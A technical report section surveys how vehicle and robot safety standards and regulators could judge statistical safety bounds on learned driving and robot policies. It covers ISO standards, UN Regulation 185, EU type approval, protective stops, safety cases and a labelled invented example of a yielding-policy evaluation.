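### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083: data and AI errors

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI. It covers harm from inadequate AI outputs as well as from development errors and hardware faults. It gives principles for building an argument for each project rather than a detailed method, on the grounds that the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. One clause covers how numerical targets and qualitative arguments work together.

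It covers data extensively. Developers analyse how flaws in a dataset could cause harm, write requirements for the data, design and build the dataset, check it, and maintain it during operation. The van's maker could apply these steps to the clips its raters compared. One requirement might be that the clips include wheelchair users and vehicles blocking a ramp. This would address a missing harm more directly than a tighter bound on the existing reward would.

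The document's method for deriving safety requirements focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples labeled with the correct answers. They can test a pedestrian detector by comparing its output with each image's label. A driving policy has no single correct answer for each moment, because the reward depends on how the whole run turns out.

The reward model itself learns from labelled comparisons, so a maker could set a requirement for its accuracy. Overall accuracy would be a weak requirement, though, because it can hide a specific error, as Robometer's did with the wrong drawer.

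No heading in the document's contents mentions reinforcement learning or reward functions. The closest is "Alignment of intention", an annex section of less than a page in ISO's August 2024 draft.

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, April 2025) covers the whole driving system. It applies to vehicles that drive themselves within set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published.

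A maker that follows the document has to define risk acceptance criteria and build a safety case. The worked examples include a numerical acceptance criterion and validation by calculating collision rates. A bound on the van's collision rate would fit there, unlike a bound on its learned return. A 17-page annex applies the AI guidance to automated driving, and again no heading in the contents refers to rewards. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication.

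ISO/IEC TR 5469, a more general technical report, covers AI in safety-related systems in every industry. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report lists the lack of a specification written in advance as one of the problems in checking AI. It also warns that continuous learning undermines earlier tests, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

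Ladkin criticises the report's description of AI, in which a model stores knowledge about the world and an algorithm queries it to produce something like a prediction. This description doesn't fit a controller that sends commands to motors and so changes what its sensors detect next. A learned driving policy is such a controller, so guidance written for predictors may not apply to it.

### Robots and the protective stop

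Robot standards instead rely on a separate safety function that overrides the learned policy when something dangerous is about to happen, which can remove the need to certify the policy at all. A common one stops the robot when a person comes too close. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and if that distance is below a limit, a safety controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, which the policy cannot prevent.

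The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (2023) rates the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The maker calculates the level from the reliability of the parts, the share of failures that self-tests detect, and whether a second channel takes over if the first one fails. The maker must also follow a controlled process for the safety function's software. Reaching the same figures through road tests would take a very long time.

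| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

If the pavement robot has a stopping function at level d, the parts of that function would fail dangerously less than once per million hours, even if the policy constantly drove the robot at people. This claim does not depend on how engineers trained the policy or what return it achieves.

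The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 includes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

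Industrial robots have long used this approach. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the first major revision of their main standard since 2011. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* explains that the new edition includes robot classes with matching requirements for safety functions. The new edition also absorbs a separate specification for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report.

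The approach is harder to use on a pavement. The robot must start braking early enough to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it, so the stopping distance is

d = v_p(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a).

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its braking deceleration, t is the reaction time of the scanner and controller, and v_p is the person's speed, which safety engineers usually assume is 1.6 metres per second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 2.4 metres of clearance, so it would stop for everybody it met on a pavement 2 metres wide.

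Slowing to 0.5 metres per second reduces the distance to about 0.9 metres, but the robot would still stop constantly in a crowd. If the maker shrinks the zone further to keep the robot moving, the scanner no longer guarantees a stop in time, and safety again depends partly on the policy.

The performance level also doesn't measure whether the scanner can detect the person. A scanner that sweeps a flat beam 20 cm above the ground may miss somebody's outstretched hand, even if none of its parts ever fails. Other hazards have no simple trigger. A scanner can't detect that the robot is blocking a ramp, and a van needs a learned model to recognise a police officer's hand signal.

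Stopping can be dangerous. A van that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, so its safety function has to drive it somewhere safer, which requires much of the software the function is supposed to supervise. A humanoid robot needs continuous control even to stand still. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall loses power and topples from its feet, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (16 mph).

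IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. ISO has therefore begun a new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. According to ISO's original proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

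Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the work. The standard is still a committee draft. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

If a learned policy keeps the humanoid upright, the maker can't simply switch it off, and the policy becomes part of the safety function. A statistical bound would then be useful, because a fall is easy to define and count. To match the failure rate for level d, the maker would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous fall. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and the earlier hours might no longer count after any change to the balancing policy. ISO 13849-1 provides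 no way for such a record to replace its requirements for how developers write safety software.

ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, such as machines that carry or assist people. The replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase. It extends to professional and commercial uses and adds information on safety functions and physical contact with people. It may suit the pavement robot better than the 2014 edition.

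China is planning compulsory standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The industry ministry opened a one-week consultation on the plans on 3 December 2026, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (周 and 张, 2026). The ethics standard would cover algorithms, the tracing of responsibility, privacy and emotional dependence on robots. The consultation is about plans to write these standards, so their technical requirements don't exist yet.

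### Validating a learned reward

None of these standards specifies how to check that a learned reward reflects what people want. Under ISO 21448, a maker could record an omitted harm as an insufficiency of specification, but only after somebody notices the omission. The data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 could improve raters' comparisons, but they include no test of whether a policy exploits errors in the resulting reward. UL 4600 leaves the method to the maker, and the robot standards mainly cover functions that work whatever the policy was trained to do.

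Research may not fill the gap soon. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions.

The standards are more useful to a maker that bounds something observable, such as collisions or failures to yield. The table shows where a maker could use such a bound.

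| Standard | Edition in December 2026 | Numbers it uses | Place for a bound on a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hardware failure rates, service record of reused components | Almost none, because nominal performance is out of scope |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets | Rate of a hazardous behaviour |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Any that the maker can justify | Evidence for a claim, or the alarm level of an indicator |
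| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Targets for AI components | Error rate of a component |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025, marked for revision | Risk acceptance criteria, collision rates | Collision rate of the vehicle |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 | 2025 and 2023 | Failure rates of safety functions | None where a safety function controls the hazard |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, replacement in approval | Failure rates of safety functions | None where a safety function controls the hazard |
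| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Not final | Possibly the rate of falls |

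## What do vehicle and robot regulators require makers to show?

Safety standards are mostly voluntary, but a company must also satisfy the law to put a driverless van on the road. Vehicle laws increasingly require makers to choose their own measure of safety and defend it. A maker could use a statistical bound for this, but who would judge it, and when, depends on the country.

### Approval before sale, or recall after it

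The EU uses type approval, in which a government authority examines a new type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. The maker submits documents and test vehicles, and the authority, or a testing firm acting for it, checks them against the rules. One certificate then covers every vehicle of that type.

Under US self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds that the vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect. As of March 2026, there was still no federal regulation for automated driving, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. A van with ordinary brakes, lights and airbags could therefore go on sale without its maker giving NHTSA any evidence about the driving policy.

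An approval authority would read the maker's bound before the first sale and could reject it. NHTSA might not see it until an investigation, which would probably concern a particular defect. A bound on the overall crash rate doesn't address that. Waymo's good crash record, for instance, did not resolve the complaint that its cars drove past stopped school buses.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, writes vehicle rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's type approvals. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries agree on Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), and each decides how to bring them into its own law. The United States, which has no type approval, belongs only to the 1998 Agreement.

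In June 2026 WP.29 adopted two rules on automated driving systems, one under each treaty. The two rules, UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26, have the same technical requirements. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted for the GTR on 24 June and three abstained, according to the meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. GTR 26 does not bind makers directly. Each member should start its own process for adopting a GTR and notify WP.29 in writing if it concludes that it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

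Both rules require the maker to have an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The maker must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, and write a safety case. After launch, it must monitor the fleet and report what goes wrong. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data (UN News, 2026). Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it would apply to the van but not to the pavement robot.

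The rules set no maximum crash rate for the van. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

Some requirements are absolute, such as the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. No bound can establish this, because a confidence limit on a failure rate is always above zero. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that no driving system could meet the requirement, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. It prefers the rules' more general principle that the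 vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk. A bound on how often the van causes a collision could support such a claim.

### The competent and careful driver

The rules also set a qualitative safety standard by requiring the vehicle to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance complains that nobody has defined this driver or said how a maker would show that its vehicle matches one. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that wants stricter oversight than the industry does, agrees that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria.

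Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the maker chooses how to interpret the phrase and explains its interpretation. It may combine several approaches, and none is presumed to be better than the others. If it uses data on real drivers, it must select and interpret the data appropriately.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against can change the amount of evidence required more than refining the statistics can. The American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted drivers. If competent and careful drivers had half that death rate, a fleet would need about 545 million miles without a death to show that it matches them, compared with 272 million for the average.

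A maker could instead model a careful driver. Suppose this driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) the driver stops within

8.3 × 1 + 8.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13 metres.

At that speed, the van would then have to avoid every pedestrian who steps out more than 13 metres ahead. The maker can stage such encounters and count the collisions. But the maker chose the one-second reaction time, and an assessor would have to decide whether it describes a careful driver or a slow one.

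### Coverage, simulation and the assessor's own tests

Regulation 185 requires metrics for how thoroughly the maker has tested. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors check whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough of the ODD to support the maker's claims.

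A bound from ordinary driving may provide little evidence of coverage. Suppose the van's operational design domain has 200 combinations of road, weather and light, and one of them occurs on one trip in 10,000. Sixty thousand ordinary trips would include it about six times. If the maker instead runs about 300 tests in each combination, also 60,000 in all, and none fails, it can bound the failure rate in any one combination at 1% with 95% confidence. For all 200 bounds to hold at once with the same confidence, it needs about 826 tests in each combination, or about 165,000 altogether.

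These tests don't show how often the van fails in normal service, because rare and common conditions count equally. Road testing is one of the three required kinds of test. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, tells customers that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but none of the passages it quotes excludes mileage.

An off-policy bound is harder to classify, because the data come from the road but a different policy was driving. If the maker learns a model of traffic from its logs and runs the new policy inside it, an assessor could reasonably treat the model as a simulation. The rules on simulation would then apply, including one from June 2026 that requires makers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Importance weighting uses no simulator, so the maker would have to justify it directly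 in the safety case, probably to an assessor who has never seen the method.

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a proposal for the guidance lets assessors base these tests on the claims in the safety case and choose conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Suppose the maker claims that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision. If that is true, the chance of any collision in 20 typical encounters is under 2%, so a single collision would be strong evidence against the claim. But assessors will tend to choose difficult encounters, where the collision rate may be higher even if the claimed average is correct. The maker can avoid a dispute by stating exactly which encounters its bound covers.

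The regulation may not settle such disputes. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of mismatches in the text, including requirements with no matching provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs). A guidance document dated 13 November and submitted to that month's WP.29 session covers how makers can provide evidence for each requirement, and is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently (GlobalAutoRegs). An earlier draft stated that the guidance adds no new obligations (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), so it would not turn a suggested metric into a legal limit.

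### Reports after launch

Once the van is in service, its maker has to notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and send periodic reports on wider trends. These reports could show that a bound in the safety case was wrong, but only if they measure the same quantity as the bound.

The Alliance argues that the draft's thresholds were too broad. The draft counted an injury if somebody needed medical attention, which the Alliance says could include a person who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It counted damage if the vehicle needed towing, although a minor sensor fault can immobilise an automated car. If the van's safety case sets a bound on serious injuries, a count of everybody who needed medical attention can't confirm or refute that bound without further information.

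Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include the miles each company drove with the system switched on, because crash counts alone aren't enough to judge how safe a system is. It also wants companies to report whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. With those details, an analyst could separate crashes that a bound was supposed to cover from crashes that happened when its assumptions didn't hold.

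Crashes are rare, so regulators are also interested in early warnings. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN drafting group with tests of several safety performance indicators on an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summary on GlobalAutoRegs). Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, meaning that, given one example of each, it identified the crash about 88% of the time.

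That score is good for a warning signal but a poor substitute for counting crashes. Suppose an alarm goes off before 80% of crashes and on 20% of normal trips. If one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 will be followed by a crash. The maker could still take a rise in alarms as a sign that the van's behaviour has changed, which may be a reason to recompute the bound.

### The argument over end-to-end driving

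The UN rules don't favour any technology, and several governments doubt that such neutral rules are enough for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the entire driving task, from interpreting the sensors to choosing a manoeuvre. The van's policy could be one of these. Japan's paper of 2 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, says such systems handle varied traffic flexibly and need less detailed maps. It also raises concerns that nobody can see how the model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

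Japan proposes that regulators identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The subject is on the drafting group's agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

A statistical bound would help with some of these concerns. It depends only on what the van does, so it can be calculated without explaining how the model decides. It can also handle behaviour that varies between identical tests. If the van hits a dummy pedestrian in 2 of 50 repetitions of the same scene, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there is about 12%, whatever made the runs differ.

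A statistical performance bound doesn't help an investigator explain a crash. The regulator will want to know which other situations could produce the same error and whether an update has removed it. With hand-written code, an engineer may be able to answer both questions by reading the faulty line. With a learned policy, the maker may have to guess which features of the scene mattered, stage many variations and count the failures in each.

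On 22 October, the Netherlands suggested that regulators require each company to have an AI management system, with procedures for handling data, developing and validating models, controlling changes and monitoring the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for technical tests for specific AI products and a new approval for each model update.

The procedures are attractive because they would still apply when the technology changed. Rules for handling data could also cover what a driving test can't examine, including who compared the clips behind the van's learned reward and which harms those clips showed. However, good procedures don't guarantee a safe vehicle. The Alliance objected to the UN's safety management rules for this reason, arguing that regulating a process sets no minimum level of performance and depends on the judgment of the people involved.

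A maker could set the missing minimum itself by refusing to release any model that fails a statistical test. Under the Dutch proposal, though, the authority would presumably audit the procedure for calculating the bound, not every new result. A maker that releases software every two weeks would then judge 26 bounds a year largely by itself.

The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have begun to examine whether a supplier could get an automated driving system approved separately from any vehicle, before a carmaker installs it. This would avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that the requirements and legal responsibility might be hard to divide. They still envisage validation in each vehicle, because a bound that the supplier measured in a small van wouldn't automatically hold in a lorry with longer braking distances and differently placed cameras.

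### The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art.

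The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation appears in a footnote to that requirement. The Commission describes it as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when such systems first enter the market. It is based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A maker may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

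The EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is a suggestion, and its strictness depends on speed. It equals about 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles at 60 mph and 1 death per 100 million miles at 10 mph, which is close to the American average for all roads. A town shuttle travelling at 10 mph could therefore meet the figure with about six times as many deaths per mile as a motorway lorry travelling at 60 mph.

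Under the EU's small-series scheme, makers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. A company running 1,500 vans for 10 hours a day would need about five and a half years to log the 30 million hours without a death that would show it meets the target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If its true rate were exactly 10⁻⁷, it should expect about three deaths over those hours. An authority that required a direct statistical demonstration before sale would never approve a vehicle, which may be why the regulation lets the maker argue its case in other ways.

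A bound on learned return might look like one of the permitted other metrics, since the maker could score recorded human driving with the same learned reward and show that the van's average is higher. But this comparison doesn't demonstrate what the regulation requires, because the van could score higher even with ten times the human collision rate. Suppose human drivers average 0.90 and the van 0.92, and a collision lowers a trip's score by 0.5. If humans collide on one trip in 100,000 and the van on one in 10,000, the extra collisions lower the van's average by only 0.000045. Comparing a bound on the van's collision rate with the human rate would address the definition directly.

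The regulation also contains tests with numerical pass marks. If another vehicle cuts in, the van has to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the van's maximum braking, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary van these are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the formula gives 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres. The van must also avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, as long as it is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it has to reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

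A van that fails 5% of cut-ins has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row. The maker could add a statistical bound from several hundred staged cut-ins, which would be much more informative than the authority's spot checks. A maker that departs from the listed parameters must document its own safety metrics and assumptions and support them with data from service. A bound could be one of these metrics.

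The national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the file. It must use targeted checks and tests to verify that the safety argument meets the requirements and that the maker follows its own procedures. Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk, but the maker stays responsible for the vehicle's safety.

The EU's compulsory data recorder would help little in calculating an off-policy bound. It stores 17 kinds of event, such as a detected collision or a request to a remote operator, with the time, position and software version. The regulation recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, enough for about six months of these events, but a policy that acts ten times a second makes that many decisions in just over four minutes. To use importance weighting, a maker must separately record what the vehicle observed and how likely each action was.

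The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but did not change the footnote. It is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h. For these systems, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car must avoid hitting anything in its path in the direction of travel. The maker therefore has less freedom to choose a metric for a car park than for a city street, presumably because a few standard tests can represent a car park much better.

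### Great Britain and China

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation system for Great Britain. The transport secretary must publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company could include a bound in its application, and officials acting for the transport secretary would assess it. The Act doesn't give a crash rate for a careful and competent driver, so the company would face the same problem as under the UN rules. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, which would let it check the company's prediction.

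China may leave makers less choice. In January 2026 its delegate told GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, that China's regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions. If a national rule prescribes a test and a pass mark, a maker can't replace the test with its own statistical bound, although it might submit the bound as supporting evidence.

### The United States after the UN vote

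The United States helped write GTR 26 and voted for it, but its own rules on driving behaviour remain voluntary. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began a consultation on new guidance for automated driving systems. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and the proposed topics include safety cases, validation methods and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA will accept comments until 31 July 2027, so a final text is unlikely before then. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

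When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR in early 2026, industry and consumer groups disagreed about whether anyone outside the company should review a safety case before launch. The Alliance accepts safety cases but argues that reviewing them before launch amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has no legal authority to do. It also says that no country has the technical capacity to assess them as thoroughly as the draft calls for, and that long reviews would delay vehicles that could improve safety. It would prefer that NHTSA audit documents and focus on problems after deployment.

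Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. This is a serious risk for statistical evidence, because a reader who sees only the final bound can't tell how many candidates failed first, whether the trips were independent, or who chose the reward. The Alliance's point about capacity is also fair, because approval from an assessor who can't check a doubly robust estimate adds little protection.

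An American maker might find a bound more useful after a recall. If the maker had corrected a policy that passed stopped school buses, a new bound on violations per encounter would show whether the correction worked, and NHTSA could compare the bound with later reports.

### Robots on pavements and in workplaces

The pavement robot falls outside the rules for cars and vans. In the EU, its maker would probably have to follow the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the maker checks compliance itself and keeps a technical file that authorities can request. If a component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent "notified body" must take part in the assessment.

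Who reviews the bound therefore depends on the robot's design. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever somebody comes too close, the learned policy performs no safety function, and the maker can assess the robot without a notified body. If the policy alone keeps the robot away from people, a notified body would probably have to examine it, and a bound on failures to yield could form part of the evidence. The same question would arise for a humanoid that uses a learned policy to stay upright near people.

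The word "self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but a maker could argue that it excludes a network trained in the factory and then frozen, even though that network is just as hard to inspect. A performance bound is much better suited to the frozen network, because the maker sells the same policy that it tested.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also classed AI safety components as high-risk if the machinery rules required a third party to assess them. It required makers to declare the components' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The EU has since amended the Act.

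American workplace law mostly regulates the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on machine-guarding rules and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. A warehouse owner could ask the robot's maker for a performance bound to use in a risk assessment, but nobody has to file a bound before the robot starts work.

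### Where a maker could file a bound

| Regime | Could a maker file a bound? | Who would judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, from about 30 January 2027 | Yes, in the safety case | Approval authority or its technical service, before sale |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, to support the maker's acceptance criteria | Approval authority or its technical service, before sale |
| Automated Vehicles Act, Great Britain | Yes, with the application | Officials acting for the transport secretary |
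| China's national rules | Possibly, beside any prescribed tests | Government vehicle authorities |
| US vehicle law | Not required before sale | NHTSA, if it investigates |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Yes, in the technical file | Notified body for some learned safety components, otherwise the maker |
| US workplace law | Not required | The employer, or OSHA after an accident or complaint |

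No public filing under any of these regimes is known to rely on an off-policy bound or a posterior bound, though some confidential documents may. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, for example, the maker keeps the detailed safety analysis, and officials inspect it at the company's offices.

American companies have another reason not to put such a number in writing. The Alliance fears that lawyers could obtain safety cases during lawsuits and present internal analyses as admissions, and it wants legal protection against this. A maker that files an upper limit of one serious injury per 10 million hours has stated in writing that it can't rule out injuries at that rate. A jury might conclude from this ordinary confidence limit that the company expected to hurt people and sold the van anyway.

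## What part could a bound play in a safety case?

A maker willing to state a bound in writing still has to decide which claim the bound supports. Safety engineers have standard methods for laying out a safety argument and looking for its weak points, and some have adapted these methods to machine learning.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Like Wagner and Carlan's, these templates divide a broad claim into sub-claims that evidence can support directly. The team calls the reason for each step a "side claim".

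If the maker uses a statistical bound to argue that a new policy yields well, the maker also has to claim, among other things, that the logs come from streets like those where the robot will operate.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a road trial in which the new robot cut in front of more people than the old one. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. If the maker collected all its logs in summer, the robot may still yield well in winter, but the maker can't show that from the logs.

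The maker can answer a defeater by collecting more evidence, simplifying the design, narrowing the claim or changing the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with outside experts to find defeaters for their templates, and their claims about existing technology are accordingly modest. For example, they consider it plausible to claim, with 60% confidence, that a detector finds 95% of the traffic lights in Vitoria.

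### AMLAS and a simulated delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such an argument while developing the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template with blanks for the evidence.

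In their example, a car must obey stop signs. They turn this into a requirement that the car's detector find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and then into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only for a stated system, environment and set of hazards, and they distinguish it from a performance claim. A bound on return is a performance claim until someone connects it to a hazard.

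AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning policies and tries it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle gains reward for approaching its destination, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The paper has a separate verification team measure the hazards directly, using its own test plan, which the developers can't see, rather than treating a high reward as evidence of safety.

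| Measure | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collides | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the training and test plans.

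The developers compared the measured percentages with the requirements without allowing for chance. With 60.2% successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is below 58%, so they had not shown that the vehicle met the 60% requirement. Near the obstacle, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 11%, which also exceeds the permitted maximum. The team required the vehicle to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. It averaged 15.9, but many missions could still have spent far longer there.

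### An invented case for a new yielding policy

The following example is invented, including its numbers. A delivery robot runs version 4 of its policy on one route between a supermarket and a housing estate, and the maker wants to replace it with version 5. Whenever a pedestrian comes within 3 metres, the policy chooses up to three times between stopping, slowing and continuing. Version 4 makes these choices partly at random, and the robot records their probabilities. A learned reward then scores the encounter from 0 to 1.

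The short encounters keep the importance weights small. If w is the weight of a logged encounter and G its score, the average of wG estimates version 5's expected score, and the average of G estimates version 4's. The improvement is therefore

J(version 5) − J(version 4) = E[(w − 1) × G].

The maker has logs of 20,000 encounters over 100 days. Encounters on the same day resemble each other, so it calculates one average per day. The daily averages have a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.030, which gives a standard error of 0.003. By Student's t-test, the 95% lower limit on the improvement is

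0.012 − 1.66 × 0.003 = 0.007.

The maker repeats this with 1,000 rewards drawn from the posterior, and the lower limit is above zero for 970 of them. It submits the result to support only the claim that, on this route, the new version yields no worse on average than the current one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects good yielding | Pedestrians who supplied no training labels, including wheelchair users, judge 400 pairs of encounters, some from staged runs of version 5 | The raters often prefer the encounter with the lower score |
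| The logs represent the route | Counts of crowds, weather and obstacles in the logs and in the month before release | Roadworks or a new school term |
| The weights are correct | Version 4, replayed on the logged observations, gives the recorded probabilities | A remote operator chose some of the actions |
| The policy is frozen | The software on the robots is identical to the tested software | A camera update changes what the policy receives |
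| The maker tested once | A test plan dated before anybody opened the test logs, and a record of every candidate | An earlier candidate failed on the same logs |

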